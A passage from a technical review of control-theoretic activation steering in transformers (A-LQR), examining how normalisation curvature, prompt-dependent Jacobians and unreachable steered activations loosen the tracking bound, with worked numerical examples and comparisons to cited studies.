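Before attention and again before the feed-forward network, the layer rescales its activation to a standard size. Layer normalisation subtracts the average entry and divides by the spread of the entries. The subtraction is linear, so all the curvature comes from the division. For an activation $x$ with the average already removed,

$$N(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2/d + c_0}} ,$$

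where $c_0$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Many recent models skip the subtraction, and the same formula applies.)

Leave out $c_0$ for the moment and let $s = \lVert x\rVert$. The output is then $\sqrt d$ times the direction of $x$. Split a push into a part along $x$, of length $as$, and a perpendicular part of length $bs$. To second order, the linear model misses $-\tfrac12 b^2$ along $x$ and $-ab$ across it, measured as fractions of the output's length. For a given total push, this gap is longest when $b^2 = 2a^2$, which makes the largest second derivative exactly $2\sqrt d/(\sqrt3\,s^2)$. A push of length $\lVert\delta\rVert < s$ can shorten the activation to no less than $s - \lVert\delta\rVert$, so the remainder satisfies

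$$\lVert r(\delta)\rVert \le \frac{\sqrt d\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sqrt3\,(s-\lVert\delta\rVert)^2} .$$

For a push of 10% of the activation's length, the linear model's error is at most 0.7% of the output's length. The bound rises to 11% for a 30% push and 58% for a 50% push, although the true worst case at 50% is about 18%.

Because the squared length is in the denominator, the linear model's error shrinks quickly as activations get longer. For the activation $(3,4)$ and the push $(-0.4,\,0.3)$, the linear model predicts the direction $(0.52,\,0.86)$, which differs from the true direction by 0.005. If the activation is $(30,40)$ and the push stays the same, the difference is a hundred times smaller. The error for the entire attention part scales the same way when the earlier tokens stay fixed, because that part receives only the normalised activation. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026),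 in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, derive the matching first-order rule that an activation turns at a rate inversely proportional to its length. A steering vector of fixed length can therefore change the direction much more in a layer with short activations than in one with long activations.

A-LQR's reference point is an average of several activations, which slightly reduces the distance over which the linear model holds. The average is usually shorter than the activations because their differences cancel, and normalisation has more curvature at shorter lengths. For example, two perpendicular activations of length 5 have an average of length about 3.5, where the curvature is twice as large.

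If $c_0$ is zero, no single $L_k$ works for every activation, because the curvature grows without limit as the activation shrinks. A positive $c_0$ caps the curvature at about $0.86/(\sqrt d\,c_0)$, reached when the activation's entries are about half of $\sqrt{c_0}$ in size. With the common setting $c_0 = 10^{-6}$, that peak is roughly 740,000 times the curvature at an activation with entries of size 1. An $L_k$ large enough to cover the peak would make the tracking bound meaningless, so any useful $L_k$ must come with a radius that keeps the activation well away from zero.

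After normalisation, the inputs to attention and to the feed-forward network are bounded. Mudarisov and colleagues can therefore treat a gated network as having a bounded rate of change, which would be false for a product of two unbounded inputs. Their experiments also suggest that layers differ greatly in sensitivity. They fed some layers' feed-forward networks the activation from before attention instead of after it. In GPT-2-large, doing this to the 18 least sensitive layers raised the model's loss by 0.02, while doing it to only four of the most sensitive raised it by 0.29. $L_k$ should vary just as widely.

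### Low-order linear models of depth

Several groups have tested linear models on real networks, but few of the tests measure the remainder. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) built a small linear model of how a push travels through the layers. They held every token except the last fixed, computed each layer's Jacobian around a prompt's own activations, and reduced the resulting model to 32 dimensions, out of 1,280 in GPT-2-large. One dimension is the concept direction, and the rest are directions that a push along it tends to excite. The reduced model predicts each layer's gain, which is the change in the final concept score per unit of push at that layer.

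They compared these predictions with gains measured in the full network on held-out prompts, for ten text-classification tasks such as toxicity and sentiment:

| Model | Average rank correlation | Average linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The agreement in GPT-2-large is striking because a prediction for an early layer passes through dozens of Jacobians, and a poor linear model would get the shape of the curve wrong. The evidence that larger models are generally more linear is much weaker, since it comes from three sizes of one old model family and the trend doesn't hold task by task.

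For the tracking bound, the trouble is how the experiment measures a gain. Write the concept score after a push of size $a$ as

$$y(a) = y_0 + g\,a + \tfrac12 c\,a^2 + \tfrac16 q\,a^3 + \dots$$

The measured gain is $\big(y(a) - y(-a)\big)/2a$, which equals $g + \tfrac16 q\,a^2$ plus higher-order terms, because the curvature $c$ cancels in the subtraction. With $g = 1$, $c = 10$ and $q = 0$, a push of 0.5 changes the score by 1.75 instead of the predicted 0.5, but the measured gain is still exactly 1. The experiment confirms that the Jacobians are accurate for small pushes, but it cannot detect the quadratic error that $L_k$ is supposed to limit.

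Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so predictions that were all half the true gain would still have a correlation of 1 with it. The pushes were small, with a length of 0.1 in the main results and up to 0.5 in a robustness check. If the entries of a GPT-2-large activation had a typical size of 1, the activation would have a length of about 36, and these pushes would be about 0.3% and 1.4% of that.

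In a second experiment, closer to steering, Nettasinghe and Joseph used the predicted gains to divide a push among the layers, then increased its overall size until the full model's concept score had risen by a chosen amount. For the same rise, equal pushes at every layer generally needed more energy (the sum of squared pushes) than this division did, often two to five times as much, and pushes at the last layer alone frequently needed ten times as much. The linear model is therefore useful for deciding where to push, but they did not use it to predict the overall size, which they found by searching on the full network.

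### Linear and nonlinear steering vectors

The same distinction applies to methods that look for steering vectors without example prompts. MELBO searches for the vector of a given length that most changes the activations at a later layer when added at an early layer. It runs the real network throughout, so the search accounts for every nonlinearity. Power steering instead uses the directions that the Jacobian from the early layer to the later one stretches most. Repeated multiplication finds these directions in about 15 runs of the model.

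In tests on Qwen3 models, the linear vectors worked about as well as the nonlinear ones on questions such as whether the model would accept being replaced by a new version. The directions found by the two methods also overlapped far more than expected by chance. One linear vector raised a small base model's accuracy on simple arithmetic from 6% to 90%, apparently by making the model work step by step.

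This is good evidence that a derivative at one point can identify directions that matter at a distance, but little evidence of how large the error is there. If every response levelled off at a tenth of what the Jacobian predicted, the ranking of directions would be the same, and so would the chosen vector. The pushes were also large. Those of about 35% of the activation's length gave consistently coherent text, and by the bound above, normalisation alone could leave a remainder of up to 17% of its output at that distance.

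### Estimating the largest safe push

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a forum post by a single author, addresses the size of the push directly. It expands the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) along a steering direction, with the same coefficients $g$, $c$ and $q$ as above, and asks when the quadratic and cubic terms together reach a fraction $\tau$ of the linear one. Setting $\tfrac12|c|a^2 + \tfrac16|q|a^3 = \tau|g|a$ and solving gives

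$$a^* = \frac{-3|c| + \sqrt{9c^2 + 24\,\tau\,|g|\,|q|}}{2|q|} .$$

With $g = 1$, $c = 2$, $q = 6$ and the default tolerance $\tau = 0.5$, the largest safe push is 0.37. This estimate is cautious because it adds the absolute values of two terms that can cancel.

Across eight models, the correlation between $a^*$ and the distance at which the response measurably stopped being linear ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. The test used 120 inputs per model and seven methods of finding directions. At the usual strength, with the direction added once at full size, the linear description failed on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method.

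That figure doesn't directly imply a large $L_k$. The loss depends on every remaining layer and on the final conversion to probabilities, whereas A-LQR needs each linear model to hold across a single layer. A relative test also fails easily when the slope is small, because if $g$ is nearly zero, even a slight curvature exceeds half the linear term, and $a^*$ shrinks toward zero although the absolute error is harmless. I read the result as a warning against using a linear model to predict how a push changes the model's final output.

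The estimate is not a guarantee either, because it uses derivatives at one point and drops all terms beyond the cubic. The attention weight that looked settled at $x = 6$ shows what such an expansion can miss.

Steering can also work well outside the linear range, where a tracking bound has no basis. In a test of making a model forget dangerous knowledge, the standard steering strength was 3 to 54 times the estimated safe push, depending on the tolerance. It removed the knowledge and kept the model's general abilities above the required level. The safe push removed less knowledge and damaged those abilities more.

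### Why an exact linear reconstruction is not local linearity

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, computes a matrix for a given prompt that reproduces the model's output almost exactly from its input vectors. The method runs the model once, records the value of every nonlinear factor, such as the attention weights, the gates and the divisors in the normalisation, and then treats these values as constants. The remaining computation is linear, and its matrix is called the "detached Jacobian".

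The function $x^2$ is the simplest example. Freezing one of its two factors at $x = 3$ gives the linear model $3x$, which has the correct value there, 9, but a slope of 3 instead of 6. At $x = 3.1$, this model gives 9.3, while the tangent line gives 9.6 and the true value is 9.61.

Normalisation behaves the same way. Freezing the divisor at $(3,4)$ gives the matrix $0.2\,I$, which correctly maps the activation to $(0.6,\,0.8)$. If the activation doubles to $(6,8)$, this matrix predicts $(1.2,\,1.6)$, but the true output stays at $(0.6,\,0.8)$, as the ordinary Jacobian correctly predicts.

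For any function, some matrix reproduces the output exactly at a single nonzero input. If the input $x$ produces the output $y$, the matrix $y\,x^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ maps $x$ to $y$. Golden's matrix is more informative because it comes from the model's own weights and can show which parts of the input contributed to the output. But control requires predicting the effect of changing the activation, which also changes the gates, attention weights and divisors.

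### Activations that no prompt produces

Skifstad and colleagues base their case for linearity largely on the similarity of Jacobians at "reachable" activations, meaning those that some prompt produces. But Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1, steering leads to an activation that no prompt produces exactly.

The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and the natural activation of some other prompt as a function of the model's weights. If the network uses suitable activation functions, this distance is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. A single setting of the weights with a nonzero distance rules out the first case, and the proof constructs one. Because there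 are only countably many prompts, the probability that any of them naturally produces the steered activation is also zero.

The premises deserve a closer look:

- **Activation functions.** As with the tracking theorem's smoothness condition, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models qualify and ReLU networks don't.
- **Random weights.** The theorem assumes weights drawn from a continuous distribution. Trained weights aren't random draws, but an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues, on which the proof relies, extends the argument to any finite number of training steps from a random start.
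- **Contrast prompts.** The proof assumes that no position holds the same token in all the prompts of a set. This is false for many real datasets, because tokenizers often put the same marker at the start of every prompt, and chat formats add fixed tokens at the end. The gap looks repairable, since tokens common to both sets tend to cancel in the difference of means.
- **Form of steering.** The theorem covers a fixed vector added at every token position. A-LQR changes only the final token and adjusts the strength to the prompt.

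A simple argument covers A-LQR's first steered activation without most of these premises. That activation is $\varphi_1(z_1) + (\lambda\mu_1 - v_1^\top z_1)K_1v_1$, so if $K_1v_1$ isn't zero, it moves along a straight line as the user varies $\lambda$. It equals any given prompt's activation for at most one value of $\lambda$. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context length has finitely many prompts, so all but finitely many values of $\lambda$ give an activation that no prompt produces.

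The argument is easy because its conclusion is weak. It applies equally to a push of a billionth of the activation's length, which would have no visible effect. Exact equality is also less meaningful on a computer, which rounds activations. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers per activation, so 16-bit storage allows at most $2^{36{,}864}$ different activations. Its 8,192-token context and vocabulary of 256,000 allow about $2^{147{,}000}$ prompts, so many different prompts must produce identical stored activations. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out rounding, but they report the same pattern when they repeated the experiments on a model with 4-bit weights.

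An activation that the theorem shows to be unreachable may still lie close to reachable ones, and for a smooth layer only the distance matters. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close to future work, but their experiments give some indication. For three models with up to about a billion parameters, they tried every token in the vocabulary at each position and looked for the natural activation nearest to the steered one. This search recovers the prompt exactly from unsteered activations, at a distance of practically zero. When the activations were steered, the nearest candidate remained far away, and it was usually the token already in the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. Prompts with up to 64 worked examples eventually changed the model's behaviour much as steering did, but their activations moved further from the steered ones.

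So the closest reachable activation found so far is typically the one the push started from, and its distance from the steered activation is about the size of the push. The search built prompts of a fixed length one token at a time, so it could have missed a prompt that gives a closer match. On current evidence, though, the reply doesn't make the push any smaller.

A bound on curvature is still needed even when a steered activation is close to a reachable one. If the two are a distance $\eta$ apart, their Jacobians differ by at most $L_k\eta$ in the Euclidean operator norm, but only if $L_k$ holds along the whole line between them, which runs through unreachable points. For example, the one-dimensional layer $x + \sin(2\pi x)/2\pi$ has slope 2 at every whole number. If prompts produce only whole numbers, comparing Jacobians at reachable points would show no difference. But the linear model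 at 0 predicts an output of 1 at $x = 0.5$, where the true output is 0.5, and an output of 2 at $x = 1$, where the true output is 1.

Trained layers are unlikely to oscillate in step with their inputs like this, but Jacobians sampled only at reachable activations can miss curvature between them. An estimate of $L_k$ therefore has to include steered activations, as the rollouts of Skifstad and colleagues do. For a single prompt, an engineer can skip the estimate and compute the remainder exactly by running the layer at the steered activation and subtracting the linear prediction. This works even if no other prompt could produce that activation.

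## Known Jacobians: one precomputed matrix for every prompt

Anyone with a model's weights can compute its Jacobians exactly, for any prompt and activation, whereas engineers who control aircraft or chemical plants usually have to estimate theirs from measurements. A-LQR gives up much of this advantage by using one set of precomputed gains for every token of every answer. Skifstad and colleagues chose this because computing new Jacobians at each step would take too much time and memory, and they justify it by the similarity of Jacobians at the same layer.

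### How a mismatch enters the bound

Let $A_k$ be the stored Jacobian and $A_k^p$ the Jacobian of layer $k$ at the nominal activation while the model processes prompt $p$. The gains come from $A_k$, so the controller doesn't know about the mismatch $\Delta A_k = A_k^p - A_k$. Repeating the first steps of the proof of Theorem 4.2 for this prompt gives

$$\delta z_{k+1} = (\hat A_k + \Delta A_k)\,\delta z_k + r_k^p(\delta z_k) - \varepsilon_k^p ,$$

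where the remainder and the nominal residual now also belong to the prompt. The theorem allows any gains, so it still holds with $\hat A_k + \Delta A_k$ in place of $\hat A_k$. The trouble is that someone who computes the bound in advance knows only $\hat A_k$.

The new term, $\Delta A_k\,\delta z_k$, is proportional to the error. It vanishes on the nominal trajectory, unlike the residual, and for small errors it outweighs the remainder, which shrinks with the square. The linear part of the error is certain to contract in one layer if

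$$\lVert \hat A_k\rVert + \lVert\Delta A_k\rVert < 1 .$$

Suppose the stored Jacobian has rows $(1,\,0.2)$ and $(0.2,\,1.2)$, and the gain is half that matrix. The closed-loop matrix is then also half the stored Jacobian, with norm 0.662. Suppose the current prompt's Jacobian differs only in the second entry of the first row, which is 0.7 instead of 0.2, so the mismatch has norm 0.5. For an error of $(0.1,\,0.2)$ before the layer, the stored Jacobian gives an error of $(0.07,\,0.13)$ after it, which is 34% shorter. The true error after the layer is $(0.17,\,0.13)$, only 4% shorter.

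The two norms add up to 1.162, so the condition fails, although the actual closed-loop matrix has norm 0.958 and still contracts. The condition is conservative because this mismatch doesn't line up with the direction that $\hat A_k$ stretches most. Another mismatch of norm 0.5 does line up and gives exactly 1.162, so a bound based only on the mismatch's norm has to cover that case.

In the uniform recursion from earlier, a mismatch of norm at most $\Delta$ at every layer turns the contraction factor $\rho$ into $\rho + \Delta$, and the condition for a settled region becomes $2L\varepsilon \le (1-\rho-\Delta)^2$. With $\rho = 0.8$, $L = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and no initial error:

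| Mismatch norm $\Delta$ | Combined factor | Long-run bound | Bound after 26 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | none | 1.58 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | none | about 240 |

The settled region disappears at a mismatch of about 0.059. Stronger feedback raises this threshold, but only to a limit, because as $R_k$ approaches zero, the closed-loop matrix on the new prompt approaches $\Delta A_k$ instead of zero. For the rule that A-LQR actually runs, $\Delta A_k$ adds to $\tilde A_k = A_k - K_kv_kv_k^\top$ in the same way.

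### A new prompt changes the layer map

The curvature constant $L_k$ limits how much the Jacobians at two nearby activations can differ only when both activations come from the same prompt. The function $\varphi_k$ for the final token depends on all the earlier tokens, so it changes from prompt to prompt.

A stripped-down layer shows how they enter. Let it have one attention head and no normalisation, and let the final token, with activation $z$, attend only to earlier tokens with activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Token $j$ gets the score $z^\top M x_j$, a softmax turns the scores into weights $w_j$, and the layer adds $V\bar x$ to $z$, where $\bar x$ is the weighted average of the $x_j$. The matrices $M$ and $V$ are part of the model. A change in $z$ shifts weight toward the tokens whose scores rise, and differentiating gives

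$$\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial z} = I + V\,C\,M^\top, \qquad C = \sum_j w_j\,(x_j-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)^\top .$$

$C$ is the attention-weighted covariance of the earlier tokens' activations, so the Jacobian depends on how varied the attended tokens are. A head that attends to a single token contributes nothing to the Jacobian, while a head that splits its attention between two very different tokens can contribute a lot.

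In one dimension with $M = V = 1$, suppose the final token's activation is 0. In one prompt the two earlier tokens have activations 0.1 and $-0.1$, and in another they have 1 and $-1$. The layer's output is 0 both times, but its slope is 1.01 for the first prompt and 2 for the second. An engineer who stored the first slope and set the gain to half that slope, 0.505, would expect each error to shrink by about half. But on the second prompt the closed-loop factor is $2 - 0.505 = 1.495$, so errors grow by about half. The final-token activations are identical in the two prompts, so comparing them could not have revealed the problem.

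Context also shifts the nominal residual. With earlier tokens at 3 and 1, the slope at 0 is again 2, but the output is 2 instead of 0. That difference affects the activation even when the trajectory error is zero.

A-LQR's reference point, the average activation $m_k^+$, doesn't belong to any prompt, so an engineer who computes a Jacobian there also has to choose which earlier tokens the layer attends to. The published formula specifies the activation but not the context. Averaging also shortens the activation, which increases both the curvature and the derivative of normalisation. For two perpendicular activations of equal length, the derivative is 41% larger at their average. Because of this shortening, part of the mismatch with individual prompts' Jacobians is likely to be systematic.

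The context changes with every generated token. Most software also caches the keys and values that attention computes for past tokens, so a steered activation becomes part of the context for all later tokens. The controller therefore changes the layer maps that it later acts on.

### What the similarity score measures

Any matrix takes some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions and stretches each by a factor, its singular value. Skifstad and colleagues' similarity score keeps only the $m$ largest of these factors, with $m$ much smaller than the number of dimensions. If $W_m$ and $X_m$ are two Jacobians reduced in this way, the score is equivalent to

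$$s = \frac{\lVert W_m^\top X_m\rVert_*}{\lVert W_m\rVert_F\,\lVert X_m\rVert_F} .$$

The numerator is the sum of the singular values of the product, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 0 when the dominant output directions of the two matrices are perpendicular, and 1 when they coincide and have the same relative strengths.

Skifstad and colleagues sampled 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored every pair for similarity. When the prompts were about unrelated concepts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and were lower in the middle. When the prompts were all about clouds, the scores varied less across layers and were around 0.5 in the middle. Both sets of scores were well above those for random orthogonal matrices. Qwen-2.5-3B and two Llama models gave similar results.

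They also tested more unusual prompts, and present the results as heat maps without numerical values. They tested four models, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, on code and legal prompts. On three smaller models they mixed code with Japanese text, and on Gemma-2-2B they also mixed code with adversarial prompts. Jacobians were more similar within a kind of prompt than between kinds, though some similarity remained between kinds. The tracking bound also became looser on such prompts.

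### What the score leaves out

The contraction condition needs an upper limit on $\lVert\Delta A_k\rVert$, and no value of the score provides one. The score ignores input directions altogether. Consider

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.2 \\ 0.6 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

$W$ and $X$ have the same output directions and stretch factors, so their score is exactly 1 even with $m = 2$. But $W$ takes the error $(1,0)$ to $(1.2,\,0)$, while $X$ takes it to $(0,\,0.6)$, and $W - X$ has norm 1.90. Multiplying one matrix by ten would also leave the score at 1.

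Real layers can't differ so freely, because every layer passes on a copy of its input. This copying contributes the same term to every prompt's Jacobian, so it cancels in $\Delta A_k$ and leaves only the differences between the computed parts. Those differences can still be large in directions outside the top $m$, which the score leaves out. A mismatch in a direction with a modest stretch factor matters as much as one in a dominant direction, since a mismatch of 0.2 anywhere was enough to ruin the example in the table.

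The score does imply a lower limit on the difference between the dominant parts. Suppose $W_m$ and $X_m$ have the same Frobenius norm $a$, and let $O$ range over all rotations and reflections of the input. Expanding the square gives

$$\min_O \lVert W_m - X_mO\rVert_F^2 = 2a^2(1-s) .$$

The actual difference is at least $a\sqrt{2(1-s)}$, because leaving the input unchanged is one of the options. The dominant parts therefore differ by at least 63% of their own size at a score of 0.8, and by at least 100% at a score of 0.5.

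This difference has rank at most $2m$, so its stretch factor in some direction is at least $\sqrt{1-s}$ times the root-mean-square of the dominant stretch factors. That multiplier is 0.45 at a score of 0.8 and 0.71 at 0.5. If the dominant factors were typically 3, a score of 0.8 would mean a mismatch of at least 1.3 between the dominant parts, enough to break the contraction condition unless the discarded parts offset it. The normalised plots don't show whether the factors are that large. Still, a score of 0.8 is weaker support for a single stored matrix than it sounds, and the comparison with random matrices is a weak test.

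Measuring $\lVert\Delta A_k\rVert$ directly would take fairly little compute. A Jacobian-vector product gives a layer's linear response to one push without forming the whole matrix, and a vector-Jacobian product does the same for the transpose. Alternating the two on the difference between the current and stored Jacobians converges to the direction of greatest mismatch. An engineer could report each layer's largest value over thousands of prompts. This sample maximum would not guarantee anything about the next prompt, but it would at least measure the quantity in the bound.

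### The cost of new Jacobians

Computing the full Jacobian of one layer in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes 4,096 Jacobian-vector products, and all 32 layers take about 131,000. Because the context changes with each token, computing exact gains would mean repeating all of these products for every token.

For Qwen-2.5-14B, Skifstad and colleagues needed 13.0 GB of memory beyond the model itself to compute the Jacobians directly, and 4.0 GB to assemble them from products. They report that the second method usually adds about 30% to the model's memory use, but for Llama-3.1-70B it added 28.3 GB to 40.7 GB, or 70%. The stored gain matrices then take up 4.7 GB for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6.2 GB for the 32-billion-parameter one.

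Generation also slows down. On one consumer graphics card, they measured these speeds in tokens per second:

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed vector | PID with setpoints | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 95.0 | 96.0 | 69.8 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.3 | 47.6 | 34.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.9 | 31.9 | 24.7 | 24.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 31.5 | 31.6 | 22.7 | 21.5 |

A-LQR reduces the model's speed by 23% to 32%. Skifstad and colleagues attribute this to the matrix multiplications in every layer. The PID controller, which doesn't need LQR's gain matrices, is about equally slow, so most of the delay probably comes from measuring and intervening at every layer. If so, faster code could remove much of the delay.

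Exact Jacobians become affordable if the controller cares about only one number. Suppose the cost penalizes the feature error at the last layer and the size of the inputs, and nothing else. The controller then needs only the row vectors $g_k = v_T^\top A_{T-1}^p\cdots A_{k+1}^p$, the sensitivity of the final feature strength to an input after each layer. One backward pass computes all of them for the current prompt. If the linear model predicts a final feature error of $c$ without steering, the cheapest inputs are

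$$u_k = -\frac{q\,c}{r + q\sum_j\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\;g_k^\top .$$

A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs, and the prompt must first run once unsteered, so each token would take about four times as much computation. But the mismatch along that unsteered trajectory is then zero, and only curvature remains. This plan is open loop within a single run unless the controller recomputes it partway through.

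### Smaller matrices for video and robot models

For video models, computing a full Jacobian is impractical even offline. The activation that Hong and colleagues control in the 14-billion-parameter Wan model has about 88 million numbers, so one Jacobian would need over 30 petabytes. They record how activations differ between 20 pairs of prompts with and without the concept, find the 64 directions that capture most of the difference, and model only those. If the rows of $P_k$ are the 64 directions at layer $k$, the reduced Jacobian is $P_{k+1}A_kP_k^\top$, with 4,096 entries. They compute this matrix with Jacobian-vector products, without forming $A_k$. Each set of directions still takes about 11 GB in 16-bit numbers.

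Hong and colleagues' test of reuse is more informative than the similarity score. For 20 prompts, they divide the Frobenius norm of the difference between each pair of reduced Jacobians by the average Frobenius norm. This ratio limits the mismatch because the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the operator norm, but the limit is loose. If all 64 stretch factors were 1, the Frobenius norm would be 8, and a ratio of 0.1 would allow a mismatch of up to 0.8. They show the ratios only as a heat map and report that they are much smaller than for random matrices. Two independent random matrices of equal size have a ratio of about 1.4, so "much smaller" could still mean a wide range of values.

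The ratio also covers only what happens inside the 64 directions. Suppose a controller tracks just the first of two coordinates, and two prompts have the Jacobians

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both reduce to 0.9, so there is no mismatch, but on the second prompt an error of 1 in the untracked coordinate moves the tracked one by 5. Hong and colleagues' theorem includes such effects in its disturbance term $\xi_i$, and they state that the guarantee covers only inputs that keep $\xi_i$ within its limit. They also warn that the linear model may be less accurate for adversarially selected prompts, and they suggest storing several local models. This would reduce the mismatch to the distance between the prompt's Jacobian and the nearest stored matrix, if the controller can tell which one is nearest.

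*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* also works with 64 directions. It compares the 16 dominant input directions of reduced Jacobians from 25 inputs across five robot tasks. This comparison complements the score for language models but ignores the stretch factors. On its measure, two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space would have an average overlap of 0.25.

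The same work includes a practical test of transfer. The feature directions, subspaces and Jacobians all came from one task, and the controller then steered the robot on that task and on four others. For the model Cosmos-Policy, the success rates were:

| Disturbance | Source task, unsteered | Source task, steered | Other tasks, unsteered | Other tasks, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | 33% | 60% | 49% | 59% |
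| Gripper position | 47% | 60% | 65% | 76% |
| Image noise | 37% | 73% | 24% | 55% |

The gains are smaller on tasks other than the source task, as we would expect from a mismatch, but each task had only 30 trials, with standard errors of up to 9 percentage points. The researchers also grouped tasks whose activations appeared to share a representation, rather than selecting tasks at random. They acknowledge that nobody can yet predict which tasks will share one, so every new setting needs its own analysis. Against image noise, adding a fixed vector had an average success rate of 67%, compared with 59% for LQR. Adding a fixed vector uses no Jacobian, so successful transfer may depend more on the feature direction than on the stored matrices.

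### LQR with estimated matrices

Control theorists have studied LQR with inaccurate matrices, mostly for systems that engineers must learn from data. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, estimate a system's matrices from experiments with random inputs and design a controller that remains stable for every system within the margin of error. The controller's extra cost, compared with the best controller for the true system, is at most proportional to the estimation error. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analyse a simpler approach that puts the estimates into the Riccati equation as though they were correct. When the estimation error is small enough, the extra cost of this approach is at most proportional to the square of the error. A-LQR also treats its stored Jacobians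 as though they were correct.

The square appears even in a single layer with a one-dimensional activation. Let the true slope be $a$, the stored slope $\hat a$, and both weights 1. Starting from a deviation of 1, a gain of $K$ gives a cost of $K^2 + (a-K)^2$. The best gain is $a/2$, but the controller uses $\hat a/2$, which adds $(\hat a - a)^2/2$ to the cost. The cost is a parabola in $K$, so a small error in the gain near the minimum adds very little.

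A mismatch between the stored and true slopes affects the tracking error more than the cost. With a stored slope of 1.1 and a true slope of 1.6, the controller's cost is 1.405, only 10% above the lowest possible cost of 1.28. But the deviation after the layer, which the tracking bound limits, grows to 1.05 instead of shrinking to the predicted 0.55. The deviation changes in direct proportion to the mismatch. Mania, Tu and Recht average the cost over an infinite time, so growing errors would make it infinite, and a near-optimal cost therefore implies stability. Over 26 layers the cost is always finite, so it can be near-optimal even when errors grow.

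Other premises also fail. Both papers assume one pair of matrices that never changes, but a transformer's Jacobians vary with the layer and the prompt. The papers also assume disturbances that are random and independent from step to step, but the prompt fixes a language model's residuals and remainders. Most importantly, the estimation error in both papers shrinks as data accumulates. A-LQR's stored matrix has almost no estimation error, and its mismatch comes from real differences between prompts, which more data can describe but not remove. Steering is easier than the theorems require in one respect, because its input matrix is exactly the identity.

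It is more natural to treat the prompt as random and choose the gains for the average case. If the Jacobians at layer $k$ have mean $\bar A_k$ across prompts and vary independently from layer to layer, the best gain is $(R_k+S_{k+1})^{-1}S_{k+1}\bar A_k$, and the recursion for $S_k$ has an extra term for the variation. Independence is doubtful, because the same prompt determines the Jacobians at every layer. But the formula suggests storing the average of many prompts' Jacobians instead of the Jacobian at the prompts' average activation, which adds no computation during generation.

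In the attention example, the slopes 1.01 and 2 average 1.505. Using half the average as the gain gives closed-loop factors of 0.26 and 1.25, so errors still grow on the second prompt. Using the whole average gives $-0.495$ and 0.495, so errors shrink on both. With full feedback, a single gain matrix contracts errors at a given layer for every prompt only if each prompt's Jacobian is less than 1 away from it in operator norm. If two prompts' Jacobians differ by 2 or more, no single matrix can do this, including their average.

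## Bounded disturbances and the published test of the bound

A linear model describes only part of what each layer does, even when the Jacobian is exact for the current prompt. The tracking theorem represents the rest as a disturbance, $d_k = r_k(\delta z_k) - \varepsilon_k$, which is the remainder minus the nominal residual.

Robust control often assumes that the disturbance has a fixed size limit. For example, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, plan robot movements under a disturbance $E_k\xi_k$, where $E_k$ is a known matrix and $\xi_k$ can be any vector of length at most 1. With such a limit, a planner can compute in advance a tube around the planned path and guarantee that the system stays inside it. Only some of a language model's disturbances have such a limit.

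### What the disturbance has to absorb

| Source | Size | Place in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal residual | fixed for a given prompt | $\varepsilon_k$ |
| Rounding | proportional to the activation's length | none |
| Jacobian mismatch | proportional to the trajectory error | none |
| Remainder | at most proportional to the squared error | $\tfrac{L_k}{2}\lVert\delta z_k\rVert^2$ |
| Sampled token | a jump between one run and the next | initial error of the next run |

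Because A-LQR's reference points are averages, they don't form a path that any run of the model would follow, and the nominal residual is not zero. Its size depends on the spread of the prompts. Suppose for the moment that all the wanted prompts share one layer map, and expand that map around the average activation $\bar z_k$ for each prompt. When we average over the prompts, the linear terms cancel, and $\varepsilon_k$ is exactly the average of the prompts' remainders. If $\sigma_k^2$ is their mean squared distance from $\bar z_k$, and $L_k$ holds at all of them, then

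$$\lVert\varepsilon_k\rVert \le \tfrac{L_k}{2}\,\sigma_k^2 .$$

In the earlier example, the activations $(1,0)$ and $(1,2)$ are each at distance 1 from their average, and $L = 0.232$. The limit is 0.116, and the actual residual has length 0.1.

With this limit, the uniform recursion's condition for a settled region, $2L\varepsilon \le (1-\rho)^2$, holds whenever $L\sigma \le 1-\rho$. At $\rho = 0.8$ and $L = 0.1$, it holds for a prompt spread $\sigma$ of up to 2. Collecting more varied prompts, perhaps to get a more reliable feature direction, makes the reference path less consistent. Real prompts also have different layer maps, and this difference contributes to the residual even if all their final-token activations coincide.

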